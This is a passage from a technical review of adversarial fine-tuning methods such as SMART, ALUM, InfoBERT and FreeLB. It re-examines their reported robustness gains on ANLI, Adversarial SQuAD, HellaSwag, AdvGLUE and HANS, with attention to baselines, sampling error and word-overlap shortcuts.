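With all the data, the RoBERTa models trained with SMART and ALUM score slightly below ordinary RoBERTa on round 1 but make up for it on rounds 2 and 3. Annotators wrote those two rounds to fool RoBERTa models, which would put ordinary RoBERTa at a disadvantage. Round 1 is the cleaner comparison, and it shows no gain. Compared with the other ordinary RoBERTa run, which scored 72.1, 48.4 and 42.7 on the three rounds, the two models score 0.2 and 0.3 points higher on round 1, which is still effectively no gain.

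The BERT-base results fit the same explanation, since ALUM's biggest gain there is on round 1, where the writers attacked BERT. But round 1 is also the easiest round, and BERT-base scores only 55.1 on it, compared with about 74 for RoBERTa, so it has a lot of room to improve. On rounds 2 and 3 BERT-base scores in the mid-forties, about what a model gets from reading the hypothesis alone. Any improvement in training would probably help BERT most on round 1.

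XLNet gives a rough check on the handicap, because no ANLI writer attacked it. With ordinary fine-tuning, Nie and colleagues' XLNet scores 67.6, 50.7 and 48.3 on rounds 1, 2 and 3. ALUM beats it by 4.7 points on round 1 and by 0.1 on round 3. The XLNet in the public repository scores 70.0, 51.4 and 49.8, or 56.6 overall, about half a point below SMART and ALUM. On round 3, where SMART and ALUM gain most over RoBERTa, ordinarily fine-tuned XLNet does about as well as they do.

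### When the training data is only ANLI

The largest correctly matched gain is in the ANLI-only setting, where Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on ANLI's 163,000 training examples without the other datasets. SMART scores 56.9 there, 5.0 points above ordinary RoBERTa-large's 51.9. The paper's text gives the gain as 5.2 points because it again uses SMART's development score of 57.1. The 51.9 is consistent with RoBERTa-large's round scores of 71.3, 43.3 and 43.0, so this baseline doesn't have the other one's arithmetical problem.

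Removing SNLI, MNLI and FEVER from the training data lowers the ordinary model's score by 2 to 3 points, depending on which total is right, and SMART's by 0.2. Jiang and colleagues present SMART as a remedy for overfitting, so it should help most when labelled data are scarce. Training on ANLI alone also means learning from unchecked labels without the cleaner datasets, and SMART's penalty may help there because it doesn't depend on the label.

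However, the ordinary model trained only on ANLI is weak on the later rounds. A RoBERTa trained only on ANLI that sees just the hypotheses scores 42.6 and 41.5 on rounds 2 and 3, and adding the context raises those scores by only 0.7 and 1.5 points. SMART's gains of 7.0 and 6.5 points could come from using the context better or from guessing labels better from the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only run of SMART would separate the two, but Jiang and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report SMART's score on ANLI-E, which would show how much of the gain holds up on unfamiliar writers. Liu and colleagues don't report ALUM's score on ANLI-E either, although they accidentally took their baseline from that subset.

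### Baselines from the same team

All the RoBERTa comparisons so far set one team's model against another team's baseline. The difference therefore reflects both the method and everything else that differs between the two laboratories, such as the code, the learning rates and how the datasets are mixed. Nie and colleagues warn in the repository that they repeat some rounds of ANLI more often than others during training, which they call important for getting comparable results. Liu and colleagues say they follow the ANLI team's setting but do not mention the repetition.

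Differences of this kind can be as large as the gains in question. When Jiang and colleagues retrained ordinary BERT-base for their GLUE experiments, it scored 91.1 on QNLI, a question-answering task recast as inference, which was 2.7 points above the published figure of 88.4. SMART then added 0.6 points. They noticed this on GLUE and used their own BERT baseline there, but on ANLI they had only the borrowed one.

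The BERT-base rows are the exception. They isolate adversarial pretraining fairly well, because Liu and colleagues pretrained both models themselves on Wikipedia and fine-tuned both without perturbations. Ordinary BERT-base scores 47.4 on the ANLI test set and ALUM scores 50.1. Adversarial steps take longer, so they also trained an ordinary model for 1.6 million steps instead of a million to match the computing time. It scored 47.8, which reduces ALUM's gain to 2.3 points. This is the best-controlled ANLI result in either paper, and it is close to the corrected gains for RoBERTa, which makes those a little more believable.

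For RoBERTa-large, the matching control would be a model with 100,000 further steps of ordinary pretraining on the same text. Liu and colleagues trained one and found it no better than the original on MNLI or a sentiment task, but they don't report its ANLI score. That score would probably be close to the original's, though further pretraining of any kind might reduce the attacked model's handicap.

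SMART has no such control on ANLI. Jiang and colleagues also did not test there how much of the improvement comes from the smoothness penalty, which uses the perturbations, and how much comes from the proximal term, which keeps the model close to its recent versions. They did test this for BERT-base on MNLI, where the full method scored 85.6, compared with 85.4 without the proximal term, 84.8 without the smoothness penalty, and 84.5 with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the gain on MNLI came from the smoothness penalty, but it is unknown whether the gain on ANLI would divide the same way.

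### Sampling error and repeated runs

A test set is a sample, and another 3,200 examples from the same writers would give somewhat different scores. If two models each have an accuracy $p$ of about 0.56 and their errors are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.56\times 0.44}{3200}} \approx 0.0124,$$

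or about 1.2 points. A 95 per cent margin is roughly twice that, 2.4 points either way. A gain of 3.3 points lies outside the margin and a gain of 2.0 lies inside it. The choice between 53.7 and 55.0 therefore decides whether the result passes the usual test of significance. On a single round the standard error is about 2 points, so the losses of 1.4 and 1.5 on round 1 are well within the noise, while SMART's 5.9 on round 3 is nearly three standard errors from zero.

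This calculation is too pessimistic, because the two models answer the same questions. Examples that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which model is better. If $d$ is the share of examples on which exactly one of them is right, the standard error of the difference is approximately $\sqrt{d/n}$. If their errors were independent, $d$ would be about 0.49, but two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model should agree much more often than that. With $d = 0.2$ the standard error falls to 0.8 points, and a gain of 2.0 points is significant whenever $d$ is below about one third.

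The papers report only accuracies, which aren't enough to calculate $d$. Calculating it would be easy, because it requires only the two models' predictions and ANLI's test labels, which are public. The appropriate test, McNemar's, uses only the examples on which exactly one model is right.

Even a paired test would not account for the randomness of training. Fine-tuning the same model with two random seeds gives two models with different scores, so a paired test can show that one model is better on this test set without showing that its method is better. Liu and colleagues average five runs for their RoBERTa results on GLUE, but neither they nor Jiang and colleagues mention repeating runs for ANLI. The three ordinary RoBERTa-large models above give some idea of how much scores can vary. They come from one team and share an architecture and four training datasets, yet their scores differ by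 up to 1.8 points. Some of that may come from tuning and some from seeds, but a gain of 2 points over one of them is hardly larger than the differences among them.

Tuning also makes the comparison harder. SMART's published settings include four learning rates, three batch sizes and three penalty weights, or 36 combinations. Nie and colleagues describe a hyperparameter search for the RoBERTa model that human writers tried to fool in round 2, but not for the final model that later work uses as its baseline. If that model was tuned less, part of the reported gain comes from tuning.

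### MAT, InfoBERT and other later results

The misplaced column persisted in work after SMART and ALUM. *MAT* (Zhong, Chen and Wang, 2023) treats fine-tuning as a game between the model's weights and the perturbation, in which each side plays a probability distribution over moves instead of a single best move. In practice, the algorithm adds noise at every step, draws several perturbations for each batch, and keeps running averages of both the perturbations and the weights. The loss is the smoothness objective, with the same published radius as SMART, $10^{-5}$.

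Zhong and colleagues list RoBERTa's 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 as development scores and leave its test scores blank, two years after the note in the repository. They write that MAT's 74.7 on the round 1 test is 2.3 points ahead of the other methods, but the only other score in that column is SMART's 72.4. Ordinary RoBERTa's 73.8 belongs there too, which reduces MAT's lead to 0.9 points and puts ordinary fine-tuning ahead of SMART. They ran five seeds only for BERT-base on GLUE.

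InfoBERT's overall score on the ANLI leaderboard is higher than ALUM's and higher than the score Jiang and colleagues report for SMART. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first limits how much information each word's representation keeps about the word, on the theory that attackers exploit the excess. The second relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding. It sets aside the words with the largest gradients as fragile and those with the smallest as uninformative, then ties the sentence's overall representation to the remaining words. FreeLB would use the same gradient to perturb the embeddings, but InfoBERT uses it only to rank words. The two terms can be used instead of embedding-space adversarial training or together with it.

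The weighted totals below come from the round scores. The gains in brackets are again over the main table's RoBERTa-large.

| Model (RoBERTa-large, test accuracy) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | 74.7 (+0.9) | 51.1 (+2.2) | 50.5 (+6.1) | 58.3 (+3.3) |
| InfoBERT | 75.5 (+1.7) | 51.4 (+2.5) | 49.8 (+5.4) | 58.3 (+3.3) |

If the ordinary model's total is 55.0, the gains from SMART and ALUM both exceed the independent-error margin, though they fall to 2.8 against the released RoBERTa. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the InfoBERT entry includes adversarial training. InfoBERT's scores are also uncertain, because HyperAI's *natural language inference on anli test*, which aggregates published results, lists them as 75, 50.5 and 47.7, an average of 57.1. It lists RoBERTa-large at 72.4, 49.8 and 44.4. The first two match SMART's test scores and the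 last matches the ordinary model's, so somebody may have copied from the wrong row.

Four methods gain between 4 and 6 points on round 3, but they share one baseline and one set of 1,200 examples, so their gains are not independent evidence. If the ordinary model happened to score low on round 3, all four gains are too large. Replacing its 44.4 with the released model's 45.5 lowers each gain by 1.1 points.

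The FreeLB paper doesn't report ANLI scores. The only ones available here are second-hand, from *Natural Language Inference on ANLI MNLI + SNLI trained (dev)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand that lists models not trained on ANLI. On the development set, an ordinary model scores 33.8 and FreeLB 35.2, a gain of 1.4 points spread almost evenly over the rounds. InfoBERT scores 36.6 without embedding-space adversarial training and 36.0 with it. All of these scores are within a few points of the 33 expected from random guessing.

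A second Wizwand list, *Natural Language Inference on ANLI all rounds (test)*, includes a 2022 method labeled ASA, with a baseline for each of two pretrained models. ASA raises BERT-base from 48.0 to 50.4, nearly the gain that Liu and colleagues measured for ALUM on the same architecture, and DeBERTa-large from 57.6 to 58.2. Neither list reports repeated runs, and the 0.6-point gain on DeBERTa-large is half the standard error for independent models.

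## Adversarial SQuAD, HellaSwag and AdvGLUE

Besides ANLI, Liu and colleagues tested ALUM's robustness on Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag. ALUM gains several points on both with BERT-base, and less with RoBERTa-large. A later benchmark, AdvGLUE, has results for SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT. These three benchmarks contain far less text that people wrote to fool a model than ANLI does, and "adversarial" means something different in each.

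### Adversarial SQuAD: distracting sentences

SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. Exact match counts answers that match a reference answer word for word, and F1 also gives partial credit for overlapping words.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. When asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

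A program drafts these sentences. It replaces nouns and adjectives in the question with their opposites, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a standard set of word vectors. It then picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list and combines it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowdworkers clean up the drafts without trying to fool a model. Five of them each correct the grammar, and three others remove sentences that are ungrammatical or contradict the true answer.

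The main version, AddSent, runs the model under test on each surviving sentence and keeps the one that lowers its score most. It therefore adapts to each model, unlike ANLI's fixed test set, but chooses from at most five sentences. AddOneSent picks one at random. Average F1 across sixteen models of the time fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 under AddOneSent.

Jia and Liang distinguish oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer after a change to the input that doesn't matter, from overstability, where it keeps its answer after a change that does. Image models that change their answers when someone adds faint noise are oversensitive. A model that gives the same answer when "Super Bowl XXXIII" becomes "Champ Bowl XXXIV" is overstable, and this is the weakness Jia and Liang's distractors exploit. A smoothness penalty trains against oversensitivity, and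 any effect it had at the scale of whole words would make a model more likely to treat neighbouring words alike, so there is no obvious reason for it to help here.

ALUM still helps. The table compares its F1 scores with those from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019), which applied embedding-space adversarial training to BERT-large. That paper's best model combines a worst-case loss on SQuAD's labelled questions with a smoothness term on extra unlabelled ones.

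| Model (F1) | Clean SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| BERT-base, pretrained for longer | 89.6 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| BERT-base with ALUM | 90.8 | 60.4 | 69.8 |
| BERT-large (Yang and colleagues) | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| The same with adversarial training | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

ALUM scores 4.2 F1 points higher on AddSent and 4.1 higher on AddOneSent than the longer-trained BERT, which had about the same computing time, compared with 1.2 points higher on clean SQuAD. Some of the difference arises because this BERT had more room to improve on the adversarial sets. ALUM closes 12 per cent of the gap between this BERT's F1 and 100 on clean SQuAD, 10 per cent on AddSent and 12 per cent on AddOneSent.

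In the large comparison in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), AddSent F1 rises roughly linearly with clean F1, though with more scatter than when the text comes from a new source. Longer ordinary pretraining gave BERT-base 1.1 points on clean SQuAD and 2.2 on AddSent. At that rate, ALUM's clean gain would predict a gain of about 2.4 points on AddSent, nearly 2 points less than it achieved. But two models are a poor basis for a rate, and Jia and Liang sampled only 1,000 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models could be as much as 2 points. ALUM may have made BERT a little more resistant to distractors than its clean score implies, but the evidence is weak.

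Yang and colleagues report a weaker result for their own method. It closes about 12 per cent of the gap to a perfect F1 on clean SQuAD (they print 13.2, which doesn't follow from their F1 scores), but only 6 per cent on AddSent and 5 on AddOneSent. They attribute the higher adversarial scores largely to better performance on normal questions and conclude that the training "cannot defend against artificial adversarial examples". It helped more on questions with many rare words. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, F1 rose by 2.2 points where rare words were most frequent and by 0.9 where they were scarcest.

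For RoBERTa-large on AddSent, Liu and colleagues report exact match and F1 scores of 72.3 and 66.0 for the ordinary model, and 75.5 and 69.4 for ALUM. The two scores must be swapped, because an answer that matches exactly also has a perfect F1, so the average F1 can't be lower than exact match. The F1 gain is therefore 3.2 points, from 72.3 to 75.5, and the 3.4 they report is the gain in exact match. The AddOneSent scores are swapped too, and F1 there rises by 2.1 points, from 79.3 to 81.4.

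In *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) varied the distance used in the smoothness penalty and tested BERT-base on Adversarial SQuAD, among other sets. Symmetric distances, the kind SMART uses, worked better on clean data and on text from new sources, while asymmetric ones worked better on adversarial sets. They report that random noise also beat ordinary fine-tuning on robustness, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on searching for the worst perturbation.

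### HellaSwag: wrong endings chosen by a classifier

HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which a model reads the start of a video caption or a how-to article and picks the real continuation from four options. In one example, a woman is chasing a dog to give it a bath, and the right answer is that she gets it wet and it runs away again. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) took the beginnings and right endings from existing text and generated the wrong endings with GPT, an early language model.

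They then filtered the wrong endings in rounds until BERT-large's accuracy stopped falling. In each round, they split the data at random, trained BERT-large on one part to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaced the generated endings it easily spotted in the other part. Crowdworkers then rated the endings, and the team replaced generated ones that the crowdworkers found realistic. On the resulting test, humans get 95.6 per cent right, BERT-large gets 47.3 per cent, and random guessing gets 25 per cent.

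In HellaSwag, "adversarial" describes how Zellers and colleagues selected the wrong endings. Nobody attacks or tries to mislead the model being tested. The training and test questions went through the same filter, so a model fine-tuned on HellaSwag is tested on questions similar to those it trained on, except that half of them come from activities or topics absent from training. A HellaSwag score is therefore close to clean accuracy on a difficult dataset, and a gain on it is mostly evidence of better generalisation.

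ALUM raises BERT-base's accuracy on HellaSwag's 10,000 development questions from 39.5% to 44.0%. Its gain over the longer-trained control, which scores 40.3%, is 3.7 points, well outside sampling error. The 39.5% matches the development score that Zellers and colleagues published for the original BERT-base, so Liu and colleagues may have copied it. This is another reason to prefer the control as the baseline.

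With RoBERTa-large, ALUM gains 1.2 points on the development set, from 85.0 to 86.2, but only 0.4 on the test set, from 85.2 to 85.6. The standard error of the difference between two independent models on 10,000 questions is 0.5 points at this accuracy, so the test gain is indistinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues picked their best model on the development set, which probably inflates the development score. Adding SMART's fine-tuning to ALUM raises that score to 86.9, but they report no test score for the combination.

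Adversarial fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to help on HellaSwag. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base with several methods and averaged five runs of each.

| BERT-base | HellaSwag | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.4 | 84.3 |
| FreeLB | 39.8 | 85.5 |
| SMART | 39.2 | 85.6 |
| Plain PGD | 36.0 | 85.2 |
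| CreAT, their own method | 40.5 | 85.3 |

All the methods used the same perturbation radius, 0.1, which is far from SMART's published setting. FreeLB and SMART gain more than a point on MNLI and almost nothing on HellaSwag, and PGD loses 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues argue that on tasks like HellaSwag, the perturbations fool the small classifier on top of the model but hardly change the representation underneath, so most of the model learns nothing from them. CreAT, which searches for perturbations that also change that representation, gains 1.1 points on HellaSwag.

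They also used CreAT in pretraining, as Liu and colleagues did with ALUM. Their DeBERTa-large reached 94.9 on HellaSwag in May 2022, up from 93.0 and within a point of the human score, so there is almost no room left to measure a training method's effect on this test.

### AdvGLUE: mostly automatic rewriting

AdvGLUE comes closest to the kind of attack that embedding-space adversarial training should resist if the smoothness argument holds. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) altered examples from five GLUE tasks so that models would get them wrong while people would still give the original label. Most of the attacks change words, through typos or near-synonyms. One replaces "bubble" with "bybble" in a film review, which flips the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. Others rearrange the syntax or add irrelevant text, such as "and true is true" at the end of a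 sentence.

The team generated the altered text against BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble, and kept only examples that fooled all three. They discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15 per cent of the words. Five annotators then labelled each example, and the team kept it only if at least four chose the original label. About 90 per cent of the automatic examples failed one of these checks, often because the attack had changed the meaning, so scores on unchecked automatic attacks may be misleading.

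AdvGLUE's test set has 4,978 examples, of which 2,546 have altered words and 1,685 have altered sentences. The benchmark classes the other 747 (15 per cent) as human-crafted. Most of those come from templates or rules for negation, the order of events and arithmetic, and 57 are Jia and Liang's distractors. People trying to fool a model wrote only the 193 examples from ANLI, about 4 per cent of the test set.

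The next table gives results for RoBERTa-large. The last three columns are simple averages over the five word-level, two sentence-level and four human-crafted types.

| RoBERTa-large | Clean GLUE | AdvGLUE | Gap | Word changes | Sentence changes | Human-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 | 56.0 | 46.2 | 29.5 |
| SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 | 38.9 | 62.0 | 47.7 | 28.7 |
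| FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 | 41.8 | 52.3 | 44.2 | 46.1 |
| InfoBERT | 89.1 | 46.0 | 43.0 | 55.4 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

None of the three methods comes close to closing the gap of about 40 points. SMART gains 3.5 points (the paper's text says 3.71), and FreeLB gains 0.3, less than it gains on clean GLUE. InfoBERT loses 4.2, even though Wang and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best. This loss is notable because Wang also led the work on InfoBERT. On BERT-large, SMART lowers the AdvGLUE score from 33.7 to 30.3.

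SMART's gain on RoBERTa depends on one small task. The overall score is the average of five task scores. On RTE, an entailment task with 2,490 training examples and 304 test examples, SMART raises accuracy from 45.4 to 70.4. It also gains on paraphrases, but it loses 7.6 points on sentiment and about 4 on MNLI. Without RTE, SMART's average is 1.9 points below the ordinary model's. If every test example counts equally, SMART's accuracy is between 1.4 and 2 points lower than the ordinary model's. Jiang and colleagues expected SMART to help most when fine-tuning on a few thousand labels, so the RTE gain may be real. But the ordinary model does worse than chance on RTE, and a second training run might have given a very different baseline.

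RTE may also explain much of the difference between SMART's results on the two types of attack. SMART gains 6 points on word-level attacks and loses slightly on human-crafted examples, which would also fit smoothness protecting against word substitutions but not human-written attacks. The word-level scores are averages over the five tasks. If SMART's advantage on RTE's word-level examples is as large as on RTE overall, that task alone supplies about 5 of the 6 points, and none of the human-crafted examples come from RTE.

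Of the 193 ANLI examples, ordinary RoBERTa gets 32 right, SMART 30, InfoBERT 28 and FreeLB 56. These models were trained only on GLUE, and even FreeLB's 29 per cent is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. FreeLB's lead is too large to be sampling error, but on all of AdvGLUE's MNLI examples it scores about 30 per cent, about 15 points below ordinary RoBERTa. Its guesses may simply be spread more evenly across the labels, which would help on examples chosen because RoBERTa confidently got them wrong.

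Much of FreeLB's advantage on human-crafted examples comes from the templates, where it scores 66.9 against 37.8, and from Jia and Liang's distractors, where it scores 64.9 against 35.1. In AdvGLUE, the correct label for every distractor is that the sentence doesn't answer the question, so a model that favours that label will do well without being better at spotting distractors. The earlier *InfoBERT* paper reported that FreeLB improved robustness "by a large margin" on other adversarial data, but the AdvGLUE results don't confirm this.

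Wu and colleagues use better controls, but on the much smaller development set. Averaged over five runs, BERT-base scores 35.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and 37.6 with FreeLB. It scores 36.4 after further ordinary pretraining and 39.1 after adversarial pretraining with CreAT, a gain of 2.7 points over the matching control. These gains are modest, accuracy remains low, and the spread between runs on single tasks is as large as 2.5 points.

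In 2021, the best model Wang and colleagues tested was an ordinary DeBERTa-large, which scored 60.9 on the AdvGLUE test set. Wu and colleagues topped the leaderboard in March 2022 with their adversarially pretrained DeBERTa-large, reporting a rise from 59.1 to 61.1. They average the scores differently from the AdvGLUE team, whose method gives a rise from 60.9 to 62.5. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 72.0 on RTE but rose from 57.9 to 63.5 on sentiment. For comparison, individual annotators agreed with the majority label on 85 to 92 per cent of the automatically altered examples, depending on the task.

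## HANS and reliance on word-overlap shortcuts

Jia and Liang's distractors exploited models' tendency to ignore a change of meaning when most of the words stay the same. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests NLI models for a similar weakness. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise (the first sentence of the pair), so they wrote templates for sentence pairs on which this shortcut fails.

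A program generated the HANS pairs from templates, 1,000 for each, and no model's answers affected which pairs went into the test. HANS therefore doesn't have ANLI's handicap for models that annotators tried to fool. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, class HANS as a test of dataset bias, separate from adversarial robustness. Cheng and colleagues use it to measure robustness to "adversarial attack", which is misleading.

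### The three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues define three versions of the shortcut:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence built from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

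Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. The dataset contains 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. In HANS, both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as non-entailment. The team chose the vocabulary so that nearly any noun could plausibly go with any verb, which keeps a model from using plausibility to guess the label.

The shortcut works well on MNLI. In 2,419 of its 392,702 training pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label for 2,158 of them, or 89 per cent. The subsequence heuristic (1,274 pairs for, 72 against) and the constituent heuristic (1,004 for, 58 against) are right even more often. Of the 261 pairs that contradict lexical overlap, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis drops, so a model can learn a separate rule for those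 and keep the shortcut.

### Why the non-entailed half is the informative one

On the entailed half of HANS, matching words gives the same answers as understanding the sentences. BERT scored 95 to 99 per cent on that half. On the non-entailed half, it scored 16 per cent on lexical overlap cases, 4 per cent on subsequence cases and 16 per cent on constituent cases, all below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

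BERT almost always answered "entailment", so its accuracy averaged over both halves was about 55 per cent, close to what guessing would give. A gain in the overall score is also hard to interpret, because a model that becomes less likely to answer "entailment" gains on non-entailed pairs and loses on entailed ones. Crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both halves, with 75 per cent correct on entailed pairs and 77 per cent on non-entailed ones. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent overall.

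Training runs also differ most on the non-entailed half of HANS. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the new top layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI, but their HANS scores varied widely.

| Non-entailed HANS pairs, accuracy over 100 runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
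|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 28 | 12 | 5 | 55 |
| Subsequence | 5 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Constituent | 13 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Subject and object swapped (part of lexical overlap) | 19 | 17 | 0 | 66 |

The last row covers pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning* (2019) reports a 20-point advantage over BERT-base on these swaps, but the standard deviation between runs of ordinary BERT is nearly as large.

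Some of the 100 models seem to have learned a different strategy from the others. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a finding by Juneja and colleagues that dividing the models by lexical overlap score gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by loss basin, with the better models in one basin and the word-matching ones in another. Both groups do equally well on MNLI, so researchers can't use MNLI accuracy to choose between them.

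With 30,000 pairs, one might expect the overall score to be steady. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why it isn't. If $c_i$ is 1 when a model gets pair $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the variance between runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\Big].$$

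If a model's results on individual HANS examples varied independently of one another between runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be at most 0.29 points. Zhou and colleagues measured 1.51 points over ten runs of BERT-base, so at least 96 per cent of the variance came from covariance between examples. Sentence pairs from the same template are so alike that a model tends to get them right or wrong together.

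The category results from the 100 runs imply a larger standard deviation for the overall score, 2 to 3 points. Depending on which estimate is right, two single runs of BERT-base must differ by at least 4 to 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### What smoothness could do to a shortcut

Embedding-space adversarial training probably leaves the word-overlap shortcut in place. A model that matches words already makes stable predictions close to a training example, so the smoothness objective has little to correct. For example, if the embedding of "doctor" in the premise moves slightly, it still matches "doctor" in the hypothesis. The worst-case-loss objective uses the correct label, but for 89 per cent of the overlap pairs in MNLI the shortcut gives the same label. Neither objective adds any information about the cases where the shortcut fails.

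Like Jia and Liang's distractors, the non-entailed half of HANS requires more sensitivity from the model. The two sentences about the doctor and the lawyer contain the same words, so the model has to distinguish them by word order.

The counter-argument is that regularisation discourages reliance on a single cue. For a linear model, the smoothness penalty amounts to ridge regression, which spreads weight across cues that predict the same thing. Suppose a model scores a pair as $w_o o + w_s s$, where $o$ measures word overlap and $s$ measures the syntactic evidence for entailment. On a typical entailed training pair, $o = a$ and $s = b$, and the score should be 1. Many pairs of weights achieve this, including one that ignores syntax. Minimising $w_o^2 + w_s^2$ picks out

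$$w_o = \frac{a}{a^2+b^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{b}{a^2+b^2}.$$

On a non-entailed HANS pair, overlap still points to entailment but syntax points against it, so $o = a$ and $s = -b$, and the score is $(a^2-b^2)/(a^2+b^2)$. A model that ignored syntax would score the pair at 1. The penalty reduces this to 0.8 if the overlap cue is three times as strong as the syntactic one, and to 0 if the two are equally strong. The penalty therefore weakens the shortcut, but the model predicts non-entailment only if the syntactic cue was already stronger.

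Word overlap is probably the stronger cue for most models trained on MNLI. If so, smoothness should help mainly where the two cues are about equally strong, which may be the case for the lexical overlap pairs on which accuracy varied so much across the 100 runs. It should do little for passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", where no run exceeded 4 per cent accuracy on the non-entailed pairs.

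Regularisation could also help indirectly by delaying overfitting, which would let a model train for longer and learn more from the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) attributes pretrained models' better scores on tests like HANS to their ability to generalise from the few training examples that do so, and finds that longer fine-tuning helps.

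### Reported HANS scores

The evidence is thin. The most detailed results come from Cheng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ALUM, and cover close relatives of SMART and ALUM but not SMART, ALUM or FreeLB themselves. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI using three different distances in the smoothness penalty, each with random noise and with an adversarial search. They also tried directly penalising the Jacobian, which measures how fast the output changes with the input. In a second experiment, they removed half of MNLI's labels but still applied the smoothness penalty to the unlabelled pairs.

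| BERT-base (accuracy) | MNLI | HANS | MNLI, half the labels | HANS, half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 | 51.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 84.5 | 62.6 | – | – |
| Random noise, three distances | 84.8 to 85.4 | 59.9 to 61.5 | 83.6 to 83.8 | 51.8 to 53.8 |
| Adversarial, KL divergence | 85.3 | 67.7 | 83.1 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, squared Hellinger | 85.5 | 63.2 | 84.4 | 51.8 |
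| Adversarial, Jensen–Shannon | 85.7 | 64.6 | 84.1 | 52.6 |

The best method raises BERT-base's score by 9.3 points, from 58.4 to 67.7, which is level with an ordinary BERT-large. This gain is unlikely to be luck. The baseline is close to the average of the 100 ordinary runs, about 57, and combining the highest score that any of those runs achieved in each category gives 65, so none of them can have scored higher than that. The gains from random noise, 1.5 to 3.1 points, are well within the variation between runs.

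Cheng and colleagues don't mention repeated runs or report results for the two halves of HANS separately. If the best model still gets about 98 per cent of the entailed pairs right, its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs has risen from about 19 to 37 per cent, which is still worse than guessing.

Part of the gain may also come from tuning. The team fine-tuned each method for between two and five epochs, chosen by its MNLI score, so the regularised models may have trained for longer than the baseline. HANS scores also depend heavily on the training recipe. Zhou and colleagues' ordinary BERT-base, trained on both SNLI and MNLI, averaged 62.3, more than 5 points above the average of the 100 runs trained on MNLI alone.

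The derivation by Cheng and colleagues casts doubt on their preference for asymmetric distances on adversarial sets. For a small perturbation $\epsilon$, they show that every distance in the family they study is approximately

$$D_g \approx \frac{g''(1)}{2}\,\epsilon^\top J^\top \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{f}\right) J\,\epsilon,$$

where $f$ holds the predicted probabilities, $J$ is the Jacobian, and $g$ is the function that defines the distance. Only the constant $g''(1)$ depends on the choice of distance, so changing the distance is almost the same as changing the weight of the penalty. Their noise has a length of 0.001 per word piece, which should be small enough for the approximation to hold. The differences of 3 to 4.5 points between the adversarial versions are therefore more likely to come from the penalty's weight, or from luck. SMART uses a symmetric distance, and the two symmetric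 versions here gain 4.8 and 6.2 points, which is a better guess at what SMART would do.

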